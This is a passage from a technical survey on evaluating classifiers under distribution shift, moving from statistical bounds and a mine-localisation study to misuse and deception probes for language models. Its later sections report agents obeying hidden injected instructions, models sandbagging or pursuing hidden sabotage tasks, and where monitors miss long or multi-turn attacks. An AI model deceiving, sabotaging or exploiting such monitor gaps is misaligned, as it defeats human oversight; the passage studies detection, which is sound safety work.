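The result of a two-sample test does not depend on the system under evaluation. In the earlier example, phones account for 60% of real conversations and 10% of test conversations but have no effect on the misuse classifier's mistakes. A two-sample classifier has an AUC of 0.75 whether it uses only the device or only the length, but only the difference in length raises the misuse classifier's error, from 3.8% to 12.8%. Large samples make harmless differences easier to detect. With a million held-out cases, a two-sample classifier's accuracy of 50.1% is statistically significant.

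A shift that is hard to detect can do more damage than one that is easy to detect. Suppose that 2% of real conversations use a new disguise that never appears in the test set, and that the misuse classifier misclassifies all of them. If nothing else changes, its error rises from 3.8% to 5.7%. Yet even the best possible two-sample classifier would reach only 51% accuracy, and with 5,000 held-out cases the test would miss the shift more than half the time.

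The size of a shift does limit the damage. For a loss between 0 and 1,

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − Q(x, y)|

TV is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that must be moved to turn Q into P. The error under P minus the error under Q is Σ [P(x, y) − Q(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y). This difference is largest when the loss is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals TV.

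If only the mix of lengths differs, TV is ½ · (|0.4 − 0.9| + |0.6 − 0.1|) = 0.5, so the upper bound on error in real use is 53.8%, far above the actual 12.8%. The bound is loose because it must hold for every possible system, including one that misjudges every long conversation and no short ones. That system's error would rise from 10% to 60%.

The best possible accuracy of a two-sample classifier is ½ + TV/2, which is 75% in this example. An actual classifier may do worse, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. An evaluator needs an upper bound on TV to limit the error in real use, so failing to find a difference cannot certify a system.

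Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived a more useful bound in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, by counting only the differences that matter to a given family of classifiers. For a yes-or-no classifier f in the family,

R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + D + λ

Two classifiers in the family may disagree with each other at different rates on P and on Q, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest value of R_Q(g) + R_P(g) that a single classifier g in the family can achieve.

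The bound follows from combining three inequalities. Wherever f is wrong on P, either g is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_P(f) is at most R_P(g) plus their disagreement rate on P. Their disagreement rate on P is at most their disagreement rate on Q plus D. They disagree on Q only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on Q is at most R_Q(f) + R_Q(g).

An evaluator can estimate D from unlabelled cases, because counting disagreements requires no labels. Measuring λ requires labels from P, because λ depends on how well any one classifier in the family could do on both distributions. If the family contained only the two misuse classifiers A and B, λ would be 10.8%, the sum of B's two error rates (4.4% and 6.4%). In the earlier example where cats and dogs swap labels, the photographs stay the same, so D is 0. But a classifier with error e before the swap has error 1 − e after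 it, so λ is 1 and the bound allows any error.

Developers who rely on the bound usually assume that λ is small. The assumption is reasonable if a careful reviewer could label cases from both places with the same rule, using only what the classifier can read. It is less reasonable if the right answer depends on something outside the text, such as who is asking.

### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled cases

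Any attempt to predict accuracy in real use from unlabelled cases faces the same obstacle. As explained earlier, Garg and colleagues proved that the prediction needs an assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs. In the weapons example, suppose a crude classifier flags every conversation that mentions a weapon. In the labelled data, 60% of conversations mention one, and the classifier is wrong about 20% of all conversations. In real use, the company can see only that the share of conversations that mention a weapon has fallen to 36%.

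- Under covariate shift, 25% of the conversations with a weapon are harmless and 12.5% of the rest are misuse, as before. The error is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%.
- Under label shift, misuse has fallen to 10% of conversations. The classifier misses a tenth of it and flags 30% of the harmless conversations, so the error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%.

So the same unlabelled data are consistent with either an improvement or a serious deterioration. A company that records more about each conversation may be able to rule one out, but only by assuming something about how the additional features relate to misuse.

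Practical methods rely on assumptions that often hold. Garg and colleagues proposed one that uses the classifier's confidence. The evaluator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test cases below it equals the error on Q. The predicted error in real use is the share of unlabelled real cases below the same threshold. For the misuse classifier, 3.8% of test conversations would fall below the threshold. If 12% of real conversations fell below it, the predicted error would be 12%. On a range of image and language datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

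The method assumes that mistakes in real use come with low confidence, as they do on the test. If a harmful request were disguised to look ordinary, the classifier would probably be wrong and confident. *ALSA* (2025) found that every rival estimator it tested was off by more than 10% on at least one dataset. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes such failures to these methods taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions a shift can bias. It therefore adds evidence from a second, more general model.

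*CorrectGuard* (2026) applies a related idea to safety filters, training or prompting separate models to predict when a filter's decision is wrong. It tested them on 13 datasets, holding out each in turn. Models that learned from examples in their prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that assumed every decision was right. The gain was generally smaller for more accurate filters.

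### Whether a better test score predicts better accuracy elsewhere

A developer who cannot predict accuracy in real use may still be able to choose the better of two systems. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence for this. It tested many models on new data from the same source as their training data and on shifted data, including rebuilt image collections, satellite photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models that were more accurate on one were usually more accurate on the other. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, the relation was close to a straight line, and it held across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

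If the line exists, the best model on the test is also the best elsewhere, although its accuracy there may be much lower. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates that accuracy by measuring how often pairs of models agree on ordinary and shifted data, which requires no labels. When the agreement rates fall on a line, the accuracies tend to fall on the same line. An evaluator can then convert a model's accuracy on Q into an estimate for P.

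Later work has confirmed the pattern on some benchmarks and found exceptions on others. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alters images by gradually increasing amounts, found that accuracy on ordinary and altered images was correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy on the altered images, but their higher ordinary accuracy explained the advantage. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models that did better on shifted data did worse on ordinary data. In these cases, the common practice of shortlisting models by ordinary accuracy would have discarded those that did best on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy the correlation.

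Averaging can also hide exceptions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted datasets for groups of examples on which the linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift fails. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples in a second setting that the most accurate models got wrong, setting aside examples that were hard to classify. Because this search selects the worst cases, it shows that such groups exist but not how common they are.

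*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the more basic criticism that many popular benchmarks show the line because they leave out the shifts that would make a shortcut fail. A shortcut that helps on Q and still works on the shifted data raises both scores. If the criticism is right, the line partly reflects which shifted datasets researchers chose to collect. The line gives some support for preferring the higher-scoring of two similar systems under a mild shift, but little if one of them may depend on a cue that will be missing in real use.

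### Holding out devices, people and time

Developers can create the expected shift and measure its effect instead of relying on the line. They can do this with a cluster split that holds out the kinds of variation the system will meet in use, such as a new hospital or later months. In a *staged* design, each test is harder than the last. The first might hold out a device, the second a device and a person, and the third might use new recordings from a later date.

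Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, applied such a design over almost three years. Satellite navigation does not work in a mine, but ore and rock distort the earth's magnetic field differently in each place, and a smartphone can measure the distortion. Two people walked the galleries of an old German silver mine with three phones. The team trained neural networks to recognise, from a few seconds of readings, which of 95 places the phone was in. Most of these places were 25-metre stretches of gallery walked in a particular direction. The score was the network's precision for each place, averaged over all places. Guessing would score about 0.01.

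The researchers trained 112 configurations, each with its own settings and choice of sensor readings, under three kinds of split. Thirty-four months later they returned with a phone that did not exist when they trained the configurations, carried by the person whose data they had held out. They could reach only 42 of the 95 places, so the last row covers only those 42, where guessing would score 0.024.

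| What was new in the test | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.992 |
| The phone | 0.797 |
| The phone and the person | 0.532 |
| The phone and the person, 34 months later | 0.343 |

Compared configuration by configuration, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.44) for a new person with a new phone. Both gaps come from the original recordings, so neither includes the effect of time. The learning-rate schedule differed slightly between the splits, but a separate check suggested that this affected precision by less than 0.01.

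Overlap between windows explains much of the random split's high score. Each example was a window of consecutive readings, and in the main setting each window started one reading after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their data. A random split therefore put near-copies of almost every test window in the training set. In matched configurations, starting a new window every 100 readings instead of every 2 lowered the random-split score by 0.26, though part of that drop came from having fewer training examples.

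The random split was also a poor way to choose a configuration. Its ranking of the 112 configurations correlated only weakly with their ranking on a new phone (0.33) and on a new person (0.30). Even this came from 16 configurations that failed on every test. Among the other 96, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 that scored above 0.95 on the random split, they were −0.56 and −0.65, so within this group a higher score on the random split tended to go with worse results on new phones and people. The rankings on a new phone and on a new person were strongly correlated with each other (0.89).

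One cause was the phone's orientation. In the silver mine, adding tilt and heading to the basic magnetic readings raised the score by a median of 0.17 on a random split, but lowered it by 0.09 on a new phone and by 0.05 on a new person. Orientation is plausibly a shortcut, since it can reveal who is carrying the phone or which walk a reading came from. The team acknowledges that a similar comparison of eight input types had too few items to rule out moderate agreement between the rankings.

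After 34 months, precision for the basic magnetic readings had fallen from 0.656 to 0.187 across all 95 places. Half of that drop arose because 53 places were inaccessible and counted as zero. On the 42 places that the researchers could reach, precision was 0.422, about 18 times the score from guessing. Changes in the magnetic signatures themselves explain at most the remaining 23-point drop, since the team had to reconstruct the positions of the missing markers and the new phone may also have contributed.

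Scoring only accessible places can also miss errors. Some configurations scored well on the 42 accessible places even though more than 40% of their predictions were for places that nobody could visit. The team therefore reports that percentage alongside the score.

Networks trained on a split that held out phones and people scored 0.343 after 34 months, against 0.333 for those trained on a random split, a difference too small to interpret. The harder split gave a more realistic estimate of performance, but it did not make the networks hold up better over time.

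Chance in training also matters, because a company usually deploys the result of a single training run. For one configuration, 34 of 77 repeated runs collapsed and predicted the same place every time. The average over all 77 was still far above guessing, so the configuration would have passed a test based on the average. Platte and colleagues recommend judging a configuration by the score that 95% of its runs exceed. For their main candidate, that score was 0.39 after 34 months.

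The study has only two people per mine and two walks in the final test, too few to estimate how much results vary between people or visits. In a second mine, the best score fell in the same order, from 0.999 on the random split to 0.826 on a new phone and 0.611 on a new person. The evidence is strong that a random split was misleading for this kind of overlapping sensor data. The gap would differ for a system whose examples do not overlap.

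### Signals that carry over between kinds of code

Whether a system still works after a shift can depend on exactly what it predicts. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge with a single "yes" or "no" whether each program was correct. The judgements were mediocre, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%. The researchers then tried to predict, without running the code, both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct.

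The researchers compared several signals, including the model's confidence in its answer, a probe trained on the model's activations, and a *value probe* that read only a small part of the activations. They had found that part by copying activations between examples and checking whether the verdict changed. They tested how well the signals transferred between the programming puzzles of LiveCodeBench and the practical tasks of BigCodeBench, in both directions, and between Python, C++ and Java. The table gives AUC for Qwen3-Coder.

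| Target and signal | BigCodeBench, after training there | BigCodeBench, after training on LiveCodeBench | Same language as in training | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct: confidence | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Verdict correct: probe | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Verdict correct: value probe | 0.579 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Program correct: confidence | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
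| Program correct: probe | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Program correct: value probe | 0.664 | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.810 |

Confidence performed about the same under either shift, because it needs no labelled training examples, but it was a weak guide to whether a verdict was right. The probes did better than confidence in familiar conditions but lost much of that lead under the shifts. On the verdict target, the value probe kept most of its advantage in a new programming language. It beat the better of confidence and the ordinary probe by 0.04, averaged over the pairs of languages, but only for Qwen3-Coder. A related method, which copies a program's activations into other examples and checks how consistently their verdicts follow, did equally well on average. For gpt-oss, neither method was significantly ahead. No predictor of verdicts carried over reliably to a new benchmark.

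Predictions of program correctness carried over better, but mostly because they identified which problems the model tends to fail. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, AUC in a new language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method, against 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well in familiar conditions as one given the finished program (0.891 against 0.886). Such predictions can help decide which problems need proper tests, but they are of little help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

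### Legal requirements and a declared operating domain

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and medicine. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to take account of the geographical, behavioural and other particular features of the setting as far as that purpose requires. Mukundan and colleagues point out that Article 10(2)(d) also covers assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and requires the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article fixes a required accuracy or a method of splitting data, so a provider still has to argue that its test is adequate. Platte and colleagues suggest staged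 results as evidence for Article 15, though they do not offer this as a legal assessment.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Its item MEASURE 2.5 calls for developers to demonstrate before deployment that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. Mukundan and colleagues note that the accompanying playbook distinguishes external validity from whether a test measures the right thing. The playbook also recommends planning how to respond when people use the system outside the conditions in which its developers validated it.

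Automated driving states those conditions more specifically, as an *operational design domain*: the roads, places, weather and traffic in which a driving system is meant to operate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this domain is part of any safety claim. Companies testing cars in California, for instance, had to report how often a human driver took over. They chose their own routes, vehicles and conditions, so a lower rate did not show that one company's system was safer than another's. Another study compared crashes per mile over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers, but its results support conclusions only about similar roads and conditions.

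A company could declare a domain for the misuse classifier in the same way, for example short conversations in English without access to tools. This brings P closer to Q without extending the test, because the company can send everything outside the domain to another safeguard. If it declared only short conversations, the error inside the domain would be 2%, but 60% of users' conversations would need another check. The software must also be able to recognise the boundary while running. It can count the messages in a conversation, but it could not tell when a conversation fell outside a domain defined by "legitimate use".

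## Safety classifiers outside their training data

A company can route everything outside a declared domain to another safeguard, but that safeguard needs to work on whatever users send. Companies therefore want classifiers that remain accurate on kinds of text that were rare or absent in training. Evidence on whether classifiers do so comes mainly from public benchmarks, competitions and one detailed study of a commercial model.

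### From activations to an alarm

A misuse classifier takes in a request or a whole conversation and outputs a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Some classifiers are language models that process the text under a written instruction. Others are probes, which use the monitored model's activations. The model splits the text into *tokens* (words or parts of words), and each of its layers represents every token by a long list of numbers, x. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights w, adds up the products for each token, and averages over the n tokens:

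score = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ

A safety probe on a model's activations takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Developers choose the probe's threshold using labelled validation data, for example by picking the score that 1% of harmless cases exceed. The probe will flag about 1% of harmless cases in real use only if their scores are similar to those in the validation set.

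A good AUC does not show that a threshold will keep false alarms at the intended rate on new data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied an AI agent that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data it processed. A probe used the agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey, with an AUC of 0.92. Gao ran each task ten times and counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any of the safe attempts. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks produced them on 18.7% to 20.0% of the test tasks. At the threshold meant to limit them to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt.

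A detector's false positive rate can be much higher when counted by task than by attempt. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts and the attempts are independent, it flags at least one attempt in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of safe tasks with ten attempts.

Gao also calculates how many harmless cases a team needs to set a threshold. If the team uses the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed the threshold is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. The team therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, enough to support a limit of about 12%, so the procedure did not set a threshold for a 10% limit.

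A threshold can also fail because the monitored model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and so the AUC, stays the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold. The prompts were identical, but the activations, which are the probe's inputs, had shifted. Recalculating the threshold from stored harmless prompts restored the target rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without new labels.

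### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because legitimate security work involves many of the same questions. They deliberately gave the training, validation and test sets different mixes of prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short, ordinary | From one Google product | From another product, no coding | From that other product, coding only |
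| Harmless: short security questions that resemble attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless: security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks: short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks: over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks: within very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks: disguised (two sets) | No | No | Yes |

The training set had about 3,200 prompts, only 41 of them attacks over several turns. The long prompts contained code from public repositories and could reach about a million tokens. To prevent leakage, the team discarded the 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks whose requests also appeared in the short training data.

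The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its validation errors. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, because attacks are rare in real traffic. The validation set had no long prompts, so the thresholds could not account for them. The validation data therefore support claims about short prompts only, and the test shows how well the same thresholds work on other prompts. The table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged and of attacks missed.

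| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
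| Maximum over tokens | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The averaging probe misses long attacks because the harmful part is a tiny share of the text. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The probe flags the prompt if there are 100 other tokens, since the average is 2, but misses it if there are 900,000, since the average is −0.999.

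An *attention probe* learns to give some tokens more weight than others, which helps but does not solve the problem. If each token of the request has 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request provides 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 4% in the long one, so the score falls to about −0.7. The paper describes attention probes as flagging too many long prompts, but in its results they raise no false alarms on long prompts and miss most long attacks.

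Kramár and colleagues' alternative, MultiMax, scores tokens in several learned ways, takes the highest score from each instead of an average, and adds up the results. In the example, the highest score is 5 whatever the length, so extra text cannot dilute it. But extra text gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly by accident. If one harmless token in ten million exceeds the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has about a 9% chance. In the study, this kind of probe missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long ordinary prompts. Two variants flagged 44% and 82% of those prompts.

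The team's preferred probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the maximum over the windows, so that one odd token matters less. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, though its training data contained no long prompts.

The paper also combines all test errors into one weighted average, which is 6.2% for the averaging probe, 2.6% for the preferred probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper states a weight of 5 for missed attacks, but these figures fit a weight of about 2. With the stated weights, they would be about 12.3%, 4.2% and 3.1% respectively.

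Some of the test sets are small. Most of the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that there were 231 such attacks. The rates for harmless conversations over several turns fit a set of 61, where a single conversation changes the result by 1.6 percentage points. The large differences between designs are still convincing, but the ranking of the best few designs is not.

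### The effect of more varied training data

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. The clearest evidence about data comes from the attention probe, which missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts, but 1.3% when trained on long ones too. Its miss rate on short attacks barely changed. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because their activations do not fit in the processors' memory.

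The preferred probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because the training data included only 41 such attacks, but the team did not vary that number. Better probe designs also made little difference when the training and test data matched. On a group of public classification tasks of this kind, a plain attention probe had a median AUC of 0.983, the same as the best alternative.

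The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. One of the resulting probes missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts, again without training on long prompts. However, the search used some long prompts to score the designs, so it could favour designs that suited them. The result is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than one from a probe chosen without using long prompts.

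The team trained each probe design 100 times and kept the probe that did best on validation data. Often, another run would have done much better on the test. The team suggests it might have picked that run if the validation set had contained a better mix of prompts.

### Calling a language model only for uncertain cases

A *cascade* combines a probe with a language model. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only the rest to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

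The main text gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3%, which fits the cost better. The error bars overlap widely. The team also chose the best thresholds using test results, which slightly favours the cascade. In real use, the share sent to Flash would depend on how many prompts are ambiguous, so a product for security professionals would presumably send more than a general chatbot.

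Google drew on these findings when it added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from the test sets, not that deployment. Attacks that adapt to the detector remain an unsolved problem for both probes and language models.

### Cues that are missing from new data

A probe may depend on an obvious difference between prompts, such as length, or on shortcuts that nobody thought to check. Wang and others (2025), cited in David and Fomin (2026), *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that probes for malicious prompts scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and failed to generalise.

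David and Fomin tried to get a more general signal by adding a short instruction after each user message that asked the model to classify it. The probe used the activations at the end of that instruction. They tested this on three open models, holding out each of the public datasets in turn. The instruction raised AUC by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama and Gemma, asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". On Llama, adding an irrelevant fact made almost no difference. The gain was small for Qwen, whose AUC was already high. The gains were also small compared with the gap of 8 to 16 points between random splits and held-out datasets that Fomin had found earlier.

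A public competition in 2026 produced a much larger fall. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes a task on detecting unsafe reasoning, part of the PAN series of text analysis competitions. Competitors received a user's query, an AI system's reasoning and its final answer, and had to judge whether the reasoning was safe. Some queries asked for harmful content, some disguised such a request, and some were harmless but contained alarming words.

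*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports macro F1 scores for several classifiers. Macro F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes.

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model trained on the labelled data | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Looking for refusals only | 0.624 | 0.350 |
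| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Votes of five language models | not given | 0.551 |
| Harmful query and no refusal | not given | 0.640 |
| Previous rule combined with further language-model votes | not given | 0.660 |

The training texts were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long on average and in one language. The test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. The validation set shared the training set's properties, so validation scores did not reveal the effect of this shift. On a test set with equal classes, XLM-RoBERTa's score of 0.448 would be worse than flipping a coin.

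Condrey replaced the trained classifier with two simpler checks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether the query was harmful and more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages to check the reasoning for a refusal. The system labelled a case unsafe if the query was harmful and there was no refusal. This scored 0.640, and adding more language-model votes raised it to 0.660, which placed third of seven teams. The winner scored 0.75. Both checks still make sense when the length and language of the text change, which probably explains the gain. But the rule wrongly flags harmless hypothetical questions that sound like attacks. It also has no validation score, so it is unclear whether ordinary validation would have selected it.

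Of those four methods, the two that scored best on validation also scored best on the test, so the table does not support Condrey's claim that better validation scores went with worse test scores. But validation was a poor guide to the level of test performance, and it put the top two methods in the wrong order.

A related PAN task involved distinguishing AI-written solutions from human ones. The training data were all mathematics, but 84% of the test cases were not. One of the strongest features in training was the heading "Final Answer", which appeared in 93.6% of training solutions but in none of the test cases, so it contributed nothing on the test data.

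### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to probe for than misuse, because whether a statement is deceptive can depend on what the model believes. Many studies create labelled examples by instructing the model to be honest or to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, did this with Gemma 2 9B, placing simple factual statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive and training probes to tell which instruction came before each statement. They then tested the probes on the model's own answers in ten deception datasets.

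A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The team trained other probes with different instructions, many of them targeting a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108, but this second gain is optimistic because the team used the test results to pick the probes. When it picked a probe using half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Much of the advantage therefore seems real, but a company would need to know which kind of deception to expect.

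Probes trained directly on each dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information needed to tell deceptive responses from honest ones. The instruction-trained probes relied on a signal that only partly overlapped with this information. The standard probe often flagged fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a company spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

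Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found similar failures in the Gemma 3 models. Probes trained on honest and deliberately false answers to factual questions had an AUC of at least 0.998 on new examples of the same kind. The table shows how probes trained on one kind of deception performed on another in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role play | Tested on MASK |
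|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.15 means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The labels may be part of the problem. In 29% to 41% of the factual examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these examples as just as deceptive as the real lies, which suggests that they detected the instruction instead of the falsehood.

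Changes in writing style also lowered the AUC, to an average of 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. After Kumar added examples in four styles to the training data, the average on four unseen styles was 0.983. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the weakness. But the second experiment used a different layer of the model, where a probe trained without the extra styles already reached 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. Adding the styles therefore raised the average by about 0.06, and the change of layer may explain much of the rest of the improvement.

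### Selecting directions and enlarging the training set

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove misleading cues from a probe's input. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). The ordinary probe's AUC was 0.706 and 0.874 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on the sandbagging dataset.

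The researchers split the activations into *principal components*, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the first 100. They then searched for the components that gave the best results on labelled examples from the target dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights to role play alone. A probe using between 8 and 15 components nearly matched one trained on the target data. This shows that such a probe can transfer, but a company without labelled examples of the new kind of deception could not find it this way.

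They therefore tried selecting components without the target data. A language model described each component from the examples with the highest and lowest values on it, and rated how likely the component was to transfer. A probe using the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.662 on sandbagging. On the insider-trading set, this closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one selected with target labels, but it closed only 25% on sandbagging, where the shift was greatest.

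Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer in *Telling FIBS*. Their FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 task families, split equally between examples with and without a knowing falsehood. They controlled for transcript length and number of messages, which a probe could otherwise use as shortcuts. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so labelling them does not require guessing what the model believes.

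The probes were tested on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an ordinary task and sometimes also has instructions to pursue a hidden one. After each action, the test added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language-model monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On the largest Qwen model, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the main language-model monitor.

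| Study | Training data | What the probe uses | New test data | AUC on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | About 200 factual statements with honest and deceptive instructions | One layer, averaged over the answer | Ten deception datasets | 0.721; 0.797 with a probe picked for each dataset |
| Kumar | Factual questions in a neutral style and four others | One layer, last token | Four unseen styles | 0.979 to 0.983 |
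| Yoo and Skapars | Role play | 19 selected directions in one layer | Insider trading (harder set); sandbagging | 0.881; 0.662 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | About 153,000 transcripts from 28 families | Six layers | Hidden tasks in SHADE-Arena | Up to 0.987 |

The tests differ in difficulty, which makes the results less contradictory than they look. Kumar's unseen styles changed how the answers were written but kept the same questions and the same kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues changed the kind of deception, and so did Yoo and Skapars. Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the setting even more, from mostly short conversations to long agent tasks. But the added question made each test case resemble a training example, in which a model gives a true or false answer about its earlier conduct.

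Model size matters too. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family, and the two studies with the weakest transfer used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. But larger models did not help Kumar's narrowly trained probes, so size is not enough without suitable training data.

The best evidence that more data helps comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose results on SHADE-Arena kept improving as they increased the training set from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. But every training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the comparison shows only that more examples from each family help. Comparing a classifier trained on 5 families with one trained on 28, using the same total number of transcripts, would directly test whether more variety helps.

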